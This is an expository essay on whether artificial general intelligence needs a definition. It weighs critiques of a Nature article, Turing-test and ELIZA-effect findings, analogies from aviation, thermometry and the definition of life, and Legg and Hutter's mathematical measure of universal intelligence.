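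Other critics say that general intelligence requires a body. The article replies that this objection reflects an anthropocentric bias, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But as Daniel Story pointed out in another comment, the article starts from an anthropocentric definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien may be intelligent and still fail the definition. The lack of a settled definition weakens the argument somewhat here, because the standard for intelligence changes partway through.

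A third objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This answer is good if general intelligence means what a system can already do, but weaker if it includes learning unfamiliar tasks, because someone who needs ten years for every new game will not learn many games.

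### What good answers are evidence of

The philosopher Edward Feser argues that Chen and colleagues confuse what intelligence is with how we detect it. Doctors diagnosed measles from its rash long before anyone knew that a virus caused the disease, but the rash is only a symptom, and other infections cause similar rashes. Similarly, conversation could be a reliable sign of intelligence in people but not in machines.

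Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a related objection at Daily Nous with an old thought experiment. A machine looks up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. It could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence therefore can't consist of giving good answers.

No such machine could exist, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows more than 10^147 different messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that can answer whatever people type must produce most of its replies in some other way. The thought experiment therefore refutes a definition of intelligence as good answers, but it weakens the inference from good answers to intelligence much less, since we can rule out the table as an explanation. Maudlin knows that the table is impossible but considers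 this irrelevant. In his view, language models are unintelligent systems that generally give good answers, and they are much smaller than the universe. But that assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about.

Maudlin's other argument is stronger. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. Engineers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect the models to sound intelligent whether or not they are. Maudlin thinks we are entitled to ask whether they produce answers in a similar way to us.

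Researchers can investigate this to some extent. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a contributor who has reviewed such research mentioned studies of mechanisms inside language models that are hard to explain as just blending training examples. The contributor also cited evidence against the idea that the models represent the world systematically. But Maudlin admits that we don't understand how people do it either. Without a theory of human intelligence, nobody can say which similarities matter, so his objection leads back toward the understanding-first view.

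### The ELIZA effect

The history of chatbots gives another reason to distrust quick recognition. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords and turned people's statements into questions, so a user who mentioned being unhappy might get a question about it. Many early users reportedly came to believe ELIZA understood them, even when someone had explained its limitations. People now call this tendency to read human qualities into simple programs the ELIZA effect.

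UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a recent Turing test that also included ELIZA. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the study, and then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, interrogators picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time, so they were right only 27 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent in Turing's prediction.

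When GPT-4.5 did not have the instructions about character, interrogators picked it as the human only 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, which is within seven points of the standard Turing had set. GPT-4o, a far more capable model that the researchers used as a baseline, did slightly worse than ELIZA at 21 percent.

These results make the game look like a poor measure of intelligence. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a character doubled its score without making it any better at mathematics or planning. Ben Bergen, who worked on the study, said that the models won by making mistakes a person would make. He thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. Judges also err in the other direction. At a 2003 contest at the University of Surrey, at least one judge rated each of the two hidden humans as a machine.

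The ELIZA effect weakens the evidence in Chen and colleagues' Turing-test tier much more than the evidence in their expert tier, because examiners can mark an olympiad solution without knowing who wrote it, and the validity of a proof doesn't depend on its author's manner.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even correct answers can mislead. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. They conclude that similar outputs can come from very different processes, and that good benchmark performance is not enough to show general intelligence.

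The experiment is good evidence that agreement on the final answer can hide an important weakness. But the researchers found the weakness by observing more behaviour, in this case how people and models handled uncertainty, and they needed no theory of intelligence to do it. If we infer general intelligence from accumulated evidence, as Chen and colleagues recommend, a weakness like this counts against the inference, and engineers can try to correct the weakness.

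The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the question itself is the larger problem. In *Turing cycles*, he objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction robots such as C-3PO. He calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so current AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, a starting point that Kenny Easwaran questioned in a comment at Daily Nous. Magnus's point makes that assumption harder to use, because if human intelligence is a collection of loosely related abilities, calling people a clear case of general intelligence does not tell us which abilities a machine needs.

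### Working with an imprecise definition

Luke Muehlhauser offered a more modest defence of vagueness in *What is Intelligence?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He thought precise definitions were important but usually came late in research. His main example was the self-driving car. Engineers had built cars that followed buried cables, and a modified 1955 Studebaker that used sound waves to detect obstacles but needed every turn programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States, driving itself for 98.2 percent of the trip. By 2013 Google's car had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but still had trouble on snow-covered roads. People could disagree about which of these was the first self-driving car, but the disagreement hardly slowed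 the engineering work.

The example shows that a field can improve its machines without settling where a category begins. But engineers could identify the remaining 1.8 percent of Navlab's trip, because a person had to take over for those parts. Nobody can similarly list what current AI still lacks to become AGI. Muehlhauser admits in a footnote that although AI researchers have many precise measures of performance, it is difficult to know how much each improvement contributes to the final goal.

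Muehlhauser's own working definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, divided by the resources it uses. By this definition, a system that achieves 60 goals using 10 units of electricity is more intelligent than one that achieves 90 using 30, because it achieves six goals per unit rather than three. One commenter on the *Nature* article wanted a comparison of this kind, between a machine and a person with the same energy and space. Chen and colleagues would disagree, since they regard efficiency as separate from intelligence.

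Some AI researchers try to avoid such choices by pointing to what a theory of general intelligence would have to explain. People master a wide range of skills they have no instinct for, from calculus to building skyscrapers, and chimpanzees do not, although the two species share most of their DNA. These researchers use "general intelligence" to mean whatever accounts for the difference. They are wary of early definitions that specify a mechanism, because such definitions assume a theory that nobody has confirmed. Deutsch's definition runs that risk if it includes his view that people create explanations by guessing and criticising.

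Like Musser, these researchers separate generality from level of skill. Evolution gave people special abilities for running, throwing and outwitting one another, and a machine might lack all of these and still be able to learn many other things. Using the term this way lets research begin without a theory. But it doesn't guarantee that a single ability explains the difference between people and chimpanzees. If several abilities do, a machine could acquire some and not others.

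### A road trip with a vague destination

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI to a road trip. Even a vague destination gives travellers a clear direction while they are far away, but they start to disagree about which way to go once they get close.

A family that leaves New York for California without choosing between San Francisco and Los Angeles can drive west for days before the choice matters. The two cities are about 560 kilometres apart and about 4,000 kilometres from New York, so the directions to them differ by only about eight degrees. By the time the family reaches Fresno, which lies between the two cities, driving toward one means driving away from the other.

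If AI research is like this, researchers need a definition of AGI more as their systems improve. A program that can converse, translate and write code is closer to AGI than a chess program on almost any definition, but the definitions now disagree about which further improvements bring a system closer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several of them. Google DeepMind looks at how well a system performs and over how wide a range. Another group compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult and finds current systems especially weak at storing long-term memories. The AI researcher François Chollet asks how efficiently a system learns new skills. A laboratory that trained its model on more kinds of office work could improve its performance and breadth without making its memory better or its learning more efficient. Whether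 the model was then closer to AGI would depend on the definition.

Irving's comparison explains how researchers could make sensible choices for decades without an agreed definition, but it does not show that their approach leads to AGI. The monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's example also went in the right direction when it climbed the tree, but climbing could not get it to the moon. Deutsch would deny that today's AI is even heading toward AGI.

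### Comparisons and verdicts

When one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at none, people can rank the two without deciding how much each task matters. Suppose an old model scores 50 on a test of programming and 30 on a test of memory, and a new one scores 70 and 40. The new model is better under any weighting of the two tests. A third model that scores 90 and 20 also beats the old one on most weightings, but it loses if memory counts for more than four-fifths of the total. To rank the third model against the old one, people have to decide how much they care about each skill, but they can do that without defining intelligence.

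An engineer commenting at Leiter Reports agreed with David Rein that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, even if they don't show whether any model has intelligence "in some absolute sense". People can also test specific predictions without agreeing on a definition. For example, another commenter there, who has a doctorate in AI, wrote that there was no reason to expect language models to produce original proofs. The mathematical results of November 2026 refuted that prediction, whatever the commenter and Chen's group mean by "intelligence".

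However, these comparisons may not combine into a measure of progress for the whole field. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that early AI researchers often judged progress only by the standards of their own research programmes because they had no shared conception of intelligence. What counted as intelligence also changed as machines succeeded at tasks that had once been hard. Two groups could each correctly claim that their systems had improved but have no common way to judge which was closer to AGI.

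The argument that progress needs no definition gives much less support to the claim that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones tested one version of that claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, a profile of human mental abilities, and efficiency in learning new skills. The answer remained open under an economic definition because nobody had shown that the systems could replace enough human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and newer models might do better, but the exercise shows how the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

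This kind of disagreement has lasted longer than Turing expected. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". When the philosopher Brian Leiter asked his readers in February 2026 whether language models had human-level intelligence, the first to reply said that they had reached it more than two years earlier, and the second wrote, "No, of course not."

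## How other sciences advanced before their terms were defined

People who think AGI research can do without a definition sometimes appeal to the history of flight. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic who helped invent diffusion models, did so in a talk in August 2025. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025) lists five achievements. A machine glided 100 metres in 1901 and 180 metres in 1902. In 1903 a powered machine flew in a straight line for 59 seconds before it crashed. In 1904 one flew for five minutes and steered in circles, and in 1905 one flew for 38 minutes under control. People could have argued for hours about which machine flew first, an argument Sohl-Dickstein thinks now looks silly. He expects arguments about AGI to look the same and calls its definition "almost an irrelevant question", although he allows that there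 will be hard cases near the threshold.

In *What is intelligence?*, a response to a talk he had heard, John Vastola (2025) writes of the Wright brothers' flights, "At no point did the Wrights need to precisely define flying", and adds that a definition probably wouldn't have helped them. He agrees that people can see AI systems improving without being able to define intelligence. But he thinks a rough definition is still useful because it helps researchers separate questions they can work on from questions they can only argue about.

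Vastola defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals under constraints". He took most of this definition from the physicist Max Tegmark and added the constraints. Without them, an impossibly large book of answers, like Maudlin's lookup table, would count as supremely intelligent. Limits on size, energy and time force real animals and machines to learn and calculate instead of looking everything up.

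### What the Wrights measured

The Wrights may never have defined flying, but they relied on exact definitions of other terms. To predict a wing's lift, engineers of the time first calculated the wind's force on a flat plate of the same area that faced the wind squarely. They multiplied the area in square feet by the square of the wind speed in miles per hour and by a number called Smeaton's coefficient. They then multiplied this force by the wing's lift coefficient, which is its lift as a fraction of the force on the plate. The Wrights took their lift coefficients from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

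According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the engineer John Smeaton worked out his coefficient to design windmills, and people accepted its value of 0.005 for almost 150 years. With that value, a 20-mile-per-hour wind would push on a 100-square-foot plate with a force of 200 pounds, and a wing of the same size with a lift coefficient of 0.5 would lift 100 pounds.

The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, when flown as a kite at an angle of 5 degrees in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. NASA reports that it could barely lift its own 100 pounds, even at a much steeper angle. By the brothers' measurements, it produced about a third of the predicted lift. They could see that something was wrong without defining flying. But they had multiplied Smeaton's coefficient by Lilienthal's to predict the lift, so they couldn't tell from the glider alone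 which coefficient was wrong.

In October 1901 the Wright brothers ran a crude test of Lilienthal's table, which implied that a small curved wing set at 5 degrees would balance a flat plate two-thirds its size that faced the wind. They mounted both on a bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode through nearly still air. The wing needed an angle of 18 degrees. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), a letter to an engineer, describes the test and reports that the brothers had used the wrong value for Smeaton's coefficient in their earlier calculations. Other experimenters had measured values about a third lower, and Wilbur preferred 0.0033. NASA calculates the modern value as 0.00327.

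This correction explained only part of the shortfall, because it reduced the predicted lift to about two-thirds of the original figure and the glider had produced one-third. The brothers built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end, to measure the lift coefficients themselves. The same wind pushed on a model wing and on flat plates, and a pointer showed the angle at which the forces balanced. In a letter ten days later, Wright explained that the sine of this angle gave the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on the plates. A reading of 30 degrees meant the lift was half that force. Because both forces came from the same wind, Smeaton's coefficient canceled out, as NASA points out, and the brothers could check Lilienthal's figures without relying on it.

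A second balance measured drag. The brothers made between 100 and 200 model wings, then chose about 30 for detailed tests, changing one feature at a time. By the end of 1901 they had the most detailed data in the world for designing wings, according to NASA, and they used it to build a much better glider in 1902. Wright also changed his mind about Lilienthal's table because of the measurements. On 6 October 1901 he was "absolutely certain" that it was seriously wrong, but by 16 October he thought Lilienthal was much nearer the truth than he had believed.

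Engineers had not even agreed on what lift was. *Transkription eines Briefes von Chanute an Merrill*, a letter of November 1896, shows that the two men defined it differently. Chanute used the vertical part of the force on a wing, while Merrill measured the force at right angles to the wind. The two definitions give the same answer in a level wind but not in a rising one. If a wind rising at 10 degrees had produced a force of 100 pounds at right angles to itself, Chanute would have counted about 98 pounds as lift and Merrill all 100. The force would also have pulled the wing forward with about 17 pounds. Engineers who mixed figures based on the two definitions could therefore have made mistakes. The Wrights avoided this by building one definition into the balance they used in their wind tunnel.

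The distances on Sohl-Dickstein's slide also need a rough definition of flying before they can measure progress. Judged only by distance, balloons were far ahead of the Wrights in 1903. Balloonists had already travelled more than 1,000 kilometres, and the Wrights' best flight that year covered about 260 metres. That flight mattered because the Wrights wanted a heavier-than-air machine that a pilot could control, and better balloons would not have produced one. They never had to state this goal precisely, but without some version of it nobody could have known which distances to compare.

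### Checking a thermometer without knowing the temperature

People working on flight could measure distance and time with instruments they trusted, but the first people to measure temperature had no such instruments. Thermometers appeared in the early seventeenth century, more than 200 years before physicists had a theoretical definition of temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists managed without one.

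*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book of the same name, explains a difficulty in measuring temperature. Nobody can observe temperature as a number directly, so scientists infer it from something they can observe, such as the length of a column of mercury, using a rule that converts length into temperature. To check the rule, they would have to compare the length with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer they already trusted.

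Instrument makers began with two fixed points. They marked 0 where the column stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, and divided the space between into equal degrees. Chang gives these readings for thermometers filled with three different liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

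The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers give the same readings at 0 and 100 because their makers set them that way. In between, their readings differ. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. They also differ on which changes in temperature are equal. When the mercury thermometer rises from 0 to 25 and then from 25 to 50, the water thermometer rises by 5 degrees and then by 21.

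Even the fixed points on a thermometer were hard to establish. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) recounts that in the 1770s the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point of water. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a more reliable fixed point by holding the thermometer in steam at a standard pressure instead of in the water.

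De Luc also tried to find out which liquid was right. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a temperature exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But his reasoning assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton did not accept this assumption, and testing it would have required the trusted thermometer that De Luc was looking for.

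In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could check without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made of different glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of one another even when they contained air at different densities, so Regnault decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

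Regnault's test needed almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. But it could not prove that air thermometers were right, because instruments can agree and all be wrong. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at high temperatures. If each gas had given perfectly consistent readings but disagreed with every other gas, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them.

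### Kelvin's definition

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought scientists had solved the practical problem of measuring temperature but not the theoretical one. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference" because it depended on how a particular gas behaved.

Thomson found a basis for a temperature scale in the French engineer Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from something hot, passes heat to something colder and does work. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses. Thomson proposed a scale on which a unit of heat does the same work for every degree it falls.

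The theory behind this scale was partly wrong. Carnot had assumed that all the heat passes through the engine, as water passes through a mill. James Joule persuaded Thomson that the engine turns some of the heat into work. In 1854 Thomson therefore adopted a new definition, on which the two temperatures have the same ratio as the heat taken in and the heat given out:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If a perfect engine takes in 500 units of heat from a hot body and gives out 400 to a cold one, the hot body's temperature is five-fourths of the cold body's. They might be at 375 and 300 kelvins, for example.

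The change did little harm to practical measurement. According to NYU's notes, something at 200 degrees on the air thermometer was at about 180 on Thomson's first scale and almost exactly 200 on his second, counted from the melting point of ice. The theoretical value for the same temperature had changed by about 20 degrees in six years, while Regnault's thermometers gave the same readings as before.

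Thomson and Joule then used the theory to correct the thermometers. They forced gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled, which showed how far real gases depart from the theory's ideal gas. Their calculations used readings from the kind of thermometer they were trying to correct. This was acceptable because the errors were small, and physicists could repeat the calculation with the corrected values. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard that is good enough, learn something with it, and use what they learn to improve the standard.

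This history suggests that measurement doesn't have to wait for a theory, but it doesn't show that measurement produces understanding by itself. *History of ‘temperature’* (2020), which traces how people used the word from medieval times onward, finds that the invention of the thermometer had little impact on the concept of temperature.

### Heat and temperature

In the mid-eighteenth century, most scientists believed that ice at its melting point needs only a tiny amount of extra heat to melt completely. Better thermometers alone could not have corrected this important mistake. *Heat* (Fenby, 1987) describes how Joseph Black, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, realised that everyday experience contradicts this belief, since snow doesn't disappear as soon as the air rises above freezing.

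Black and his students hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. In Fenby's example, the water warmed by 14°F per hour and the ice took ten hours to melt. If both absorbed heat at the same rate, melting the ice took as much heat as warming the same mass of water by 140°F. Yet even a perfectly accurate thermometer in the melting ice would have stayed at 32°F throughout, with no sign that the ice was absorbing heat.

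Black got nearly the same answer by mixing boiling water with an equal mass of ice, which left him with water at 50°F. The hot water had cooled by 162 degrees, but the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting the ice had used enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 144 degrees.

To make sense of these results, Black had to distinguish the quantity of heat in a thing from its temperature, but he did not have to know what heat was. He was inclined to think, wrongly, that it was a material substance, but he emphasised that people could measure it whether or not it was. The average of his results is within 2 percent of the modern value. Deutsch has compared AI research to medicine based on the theory of bodily humours, but Black's case shows that researchers with a wrong theory can still make accurate measurements.

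Black's work also supports a weaker version of the understanding-first view. Scientists had been using one idea for both heat and temperature, and they could not have learned how much heat the ice had absorbed by taking more temperature readings. "Intelligence" may have the same problem, since people use the word both for what someone can already do and for how quickly they learn. To design the right test of whether a machine is getting better at learning, researchers first have to separate these two abilities, though they don't need a complete theory of either.

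### The definition of life

Biologists have made great progress without agreeing on a definition of life. They discovered evolution, the structure of DNA and the genetic code, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life... and Why You Should as Well* (2012) that biologists can stop looking for a definition.

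Machery argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. Scientists might try to define life as people ordinarily understand it, but psychological research suggests that people don't classify things as living by a fixed set of conditions, so no definition will fit. If scientists try to define a scientific concept instead, evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and researchers who simulate life on computers will each produce a definition that suits their own work, and there will be no good reason to choose one for everybody.

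Scientists who look for life on other planets have a harder time accepting the lack of an agreed definition, because they need to know what would count as finding life. NASA's working definition of life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. That is hard to use on a mission, since a spacecraft can't wait for something to evolve. Scientists need signs they can check in days or weeks.

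The Viking landers showed in 1976 how difficult it is to choose these signs. In one experiment, a lander added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were eating the nutrients. Heating the soil first largely prevented the reaction, as it would if the heat had killed the microbes. But another instrument found no convincing evidence of organic molecules from Mars, and most scientists concluded that reactive chemicals in the soil had produced the gas. Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, continued to argue that it had detected life. Both sides had the same readings but disagreed about what evidence would be enough to show that something was alive.

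Carol Cleland and Christopher Chyba argue in *Defining "Life"* (2002) that a better definition will not end such disputes. They compare biologists with people who tried to define water before anyone knew it was H2O. In their view, biologists first need a general theory of living things, which is hard to develop because all known life seems to share a common ancestor. Deutsch says something similar about intelligence. But Cleland wants scientists to search for life even before they have a theory of life, using tentative criteria that would help them notice strange cases worth investigating.

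Leonardo Bich and Sara Green replied to Machery more directly in *Is Defining Life Pointless?* (2018). They think definitions are useful research tools even if none captures what life is, because definitions influence which experiments scientists run and how they judge the results. For example, a team that thinks of life mainly as metabolism might look for waste gases, while a team that emphasises evolution might look for molecules that can store genetic information. Wang makes the same point about definitions of intelligence.

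Machery's advice is good for a biologist who studies frogs, since nobody doubts that frogs are alive, but it is less helpful to a scientist deciding whether an ambiguous soil sample from Mars contains life. The advice also suits AI researchers who are making a translation program more accurate. Deciding whether a system is an AGI is more like judging the Mars sample.

### Does intelligence have a unit?

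Sohl-Dickstein's comparison works well partly because distance has a unit. Anyone who accepts the measurements must agree that a 180-metre glide is 80 metres longer than a 100-metre one. Intelligence has no agreed unit. Vastola borrows an analogy from Tegmark, who imagines an "athletic quotient" meant to rank all Olympic athletes by a single number. The bulk that helps a weightlifter lift 500 kilograms would probably hinder a gymnast. If intelligence is similar, we can measure progress at particular tasks but may not be able to add it up into a single total.

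One measure in Sohl-Dickstein's talk does have a unit. Researchers timed people doing various software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model could complete in about half its attempts. In the results he showed, that length doubled roughly every seven months. Minutes of human work are a real unit, but they raise the same question as degrees on a water thermometer. Doubling the length from one hour to two might require a much larger or smaller improvement in ability than doubling it from eight to sixteen.

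When an audience member asked whether tests might miss the abilities people care about, Sohl-Dickstein said he couldn't entirely rule it out, but he thought that people who can't quantify what is missing have a high burden of proof. It is reasonable to ask for evidence, but the lack of a measurement is a poor reason to assume that nothing is missing. Nobody had measured the heat needed to melt ice before Black did, and it turned out to be very large.

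Thermometry is a closer parallel to AI than flight is, because scientists lacked a definition of the quantity they were trying to measure. It also gives some grounds for optimism, since they began with instruments that disagreed and gradually improved them. But Regnault could treat disagreement between thermometers as a fault in the instruments because he assumed that each thing had only one temperature. AI researchers can't safely make the same assumption about intelligence. When two tests rank the same systems differently, one of the tests may be bad, or the two may measure different abilities.

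## Mathematical definitions and the tests built on them

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and his colleague Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they could not tie it to language, human senses or school subjects. Kelvin had done something similar for temperature by giving it a definition that did not depend on how any particular gas behaves.

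Legg and Hutter developed their definition of intelligence from existing ones. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some have little in common. Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, while Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". But Legg and Hutter noticed three recurring ideas. Intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these ideas by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Luke Muehlhauser later adopted this definition but divided the ability by the resources used.

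Many of the 71 definitions mention learning, reasoning or understanding but not goals. Legg and Hutter reply that these abilities are implicit in their definition, because an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. Even if they are, understanding then matters only as a means to success. Philosophers such as Maudlin, who deny that intelligence consists of giving good answers, would object to this even before the definition is put into mathematical form.

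### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
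- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that we multiply each expected reward by its weight and add up the results.
- Υ(π) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

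Rewards take the place of instructions, much as trainers use food to show an animal what they want. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, both land heads on 81 percent of tosses, and an agent that notices this will change its guess to two.

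There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all equal weight. They gave simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Test writers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

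Legg and Hutter used the formula to rank some imaginary agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and one that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. They put the chess computer Deep Blue below this simple learner, since Deep Blue does well only at chess. An agent that plans two steps ahead scores higher than one that plans a single step. They illustrate this with a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing but sliding down afterwards earns sixteen times as much as resting at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts.

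### A case with three environments

The ranking of Deep Blue depends on the choice of reference machine, which is Legg and Hutter's term for the language a program is written in. The shortest program that describes an environment can be long in one language and short in another.

Suppose there are only three environments: chess, a maze and the coin game. One description language has a built-in command for chess, so describing chess takes 1 bit, the maze 2 and the coin game 3. A second language has a built-in command for the coin game instead, so the coin game takes 1 bit and chess takes 3. A specialist earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere, and a generalist earns half the reward in every environment.

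| Environment | Weight in first language | Weight in second language | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin game | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first language the specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and the generalist scores 1/2 × 7/8 = 0.4375, so the specialist ranks as more intelligent. In the second language the specialist scores 0.125 and the generalist still scores 0.4375, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

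The standard mathematical reply to this worry is that a translation program of fixed length can convert between any two general-purpose languages, so description lengths in the two never differ by more than a constant. That is reassuring when a program uses simple descriptions to predict a long series of numbers, because a poor choice of language causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, which hardly matter after a million predictions. But in the formula for intelligence the description length is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and further experience does not correct this.

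*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of language. It describes an environment where an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI never gets any reward, while an agent that takes any other first action gets full reward forever. If the chosen language gives this environment 99 percent of the weight, for example, then AIXI, which is meant to be optimal, scores at most 0.01, and any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. The paper also proves that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language brings its score as close to the maximum as anyone likes.

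Leike and Hutter call these languages unnatural, and nobody would choose them for any other purpose, but it is hard to say which language is natural. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested that it may be useful to pick the reference machine with the fewest internal states, which would settle the matter by convention. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by working out how easily machines can simulate one another, but proved that the calculation has no stable answer. Kelvin succeeded with temperature because all perfect heat engines give the same temperature scale. No one has found a comparable reason for all description languages to give the same measure of intelligence.

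The argument that progress needs no definition includes the idea that people can rank two systems without weighting the tasks if one is better at some tasks and worse at none. Leike and Hutter also prove in the same paper that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. For any agent, someone can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival for doing anything else. People can therefore rank systems without weights only if they first decide which tasks to leave out.

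### Why nobody can compute the score

Calculating an agent's universal intelligence requires finding the shortest program that produces each environment. The obvious method is to run every program shorter than the best one known and see whether any produces the same environment. But some programs never stop, and Turing proved in the 1930s that there is no general method for identifying them. If a short program has been running for a year, a researcher can't know whether it is about to produce the answer or will run forever. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this problem among the measure's major limitations.

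Legg and Hutter knew about the problem but accepted it because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, somebody could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. The same reasoning is a good argument against defining AGI as a score on a particular exam.

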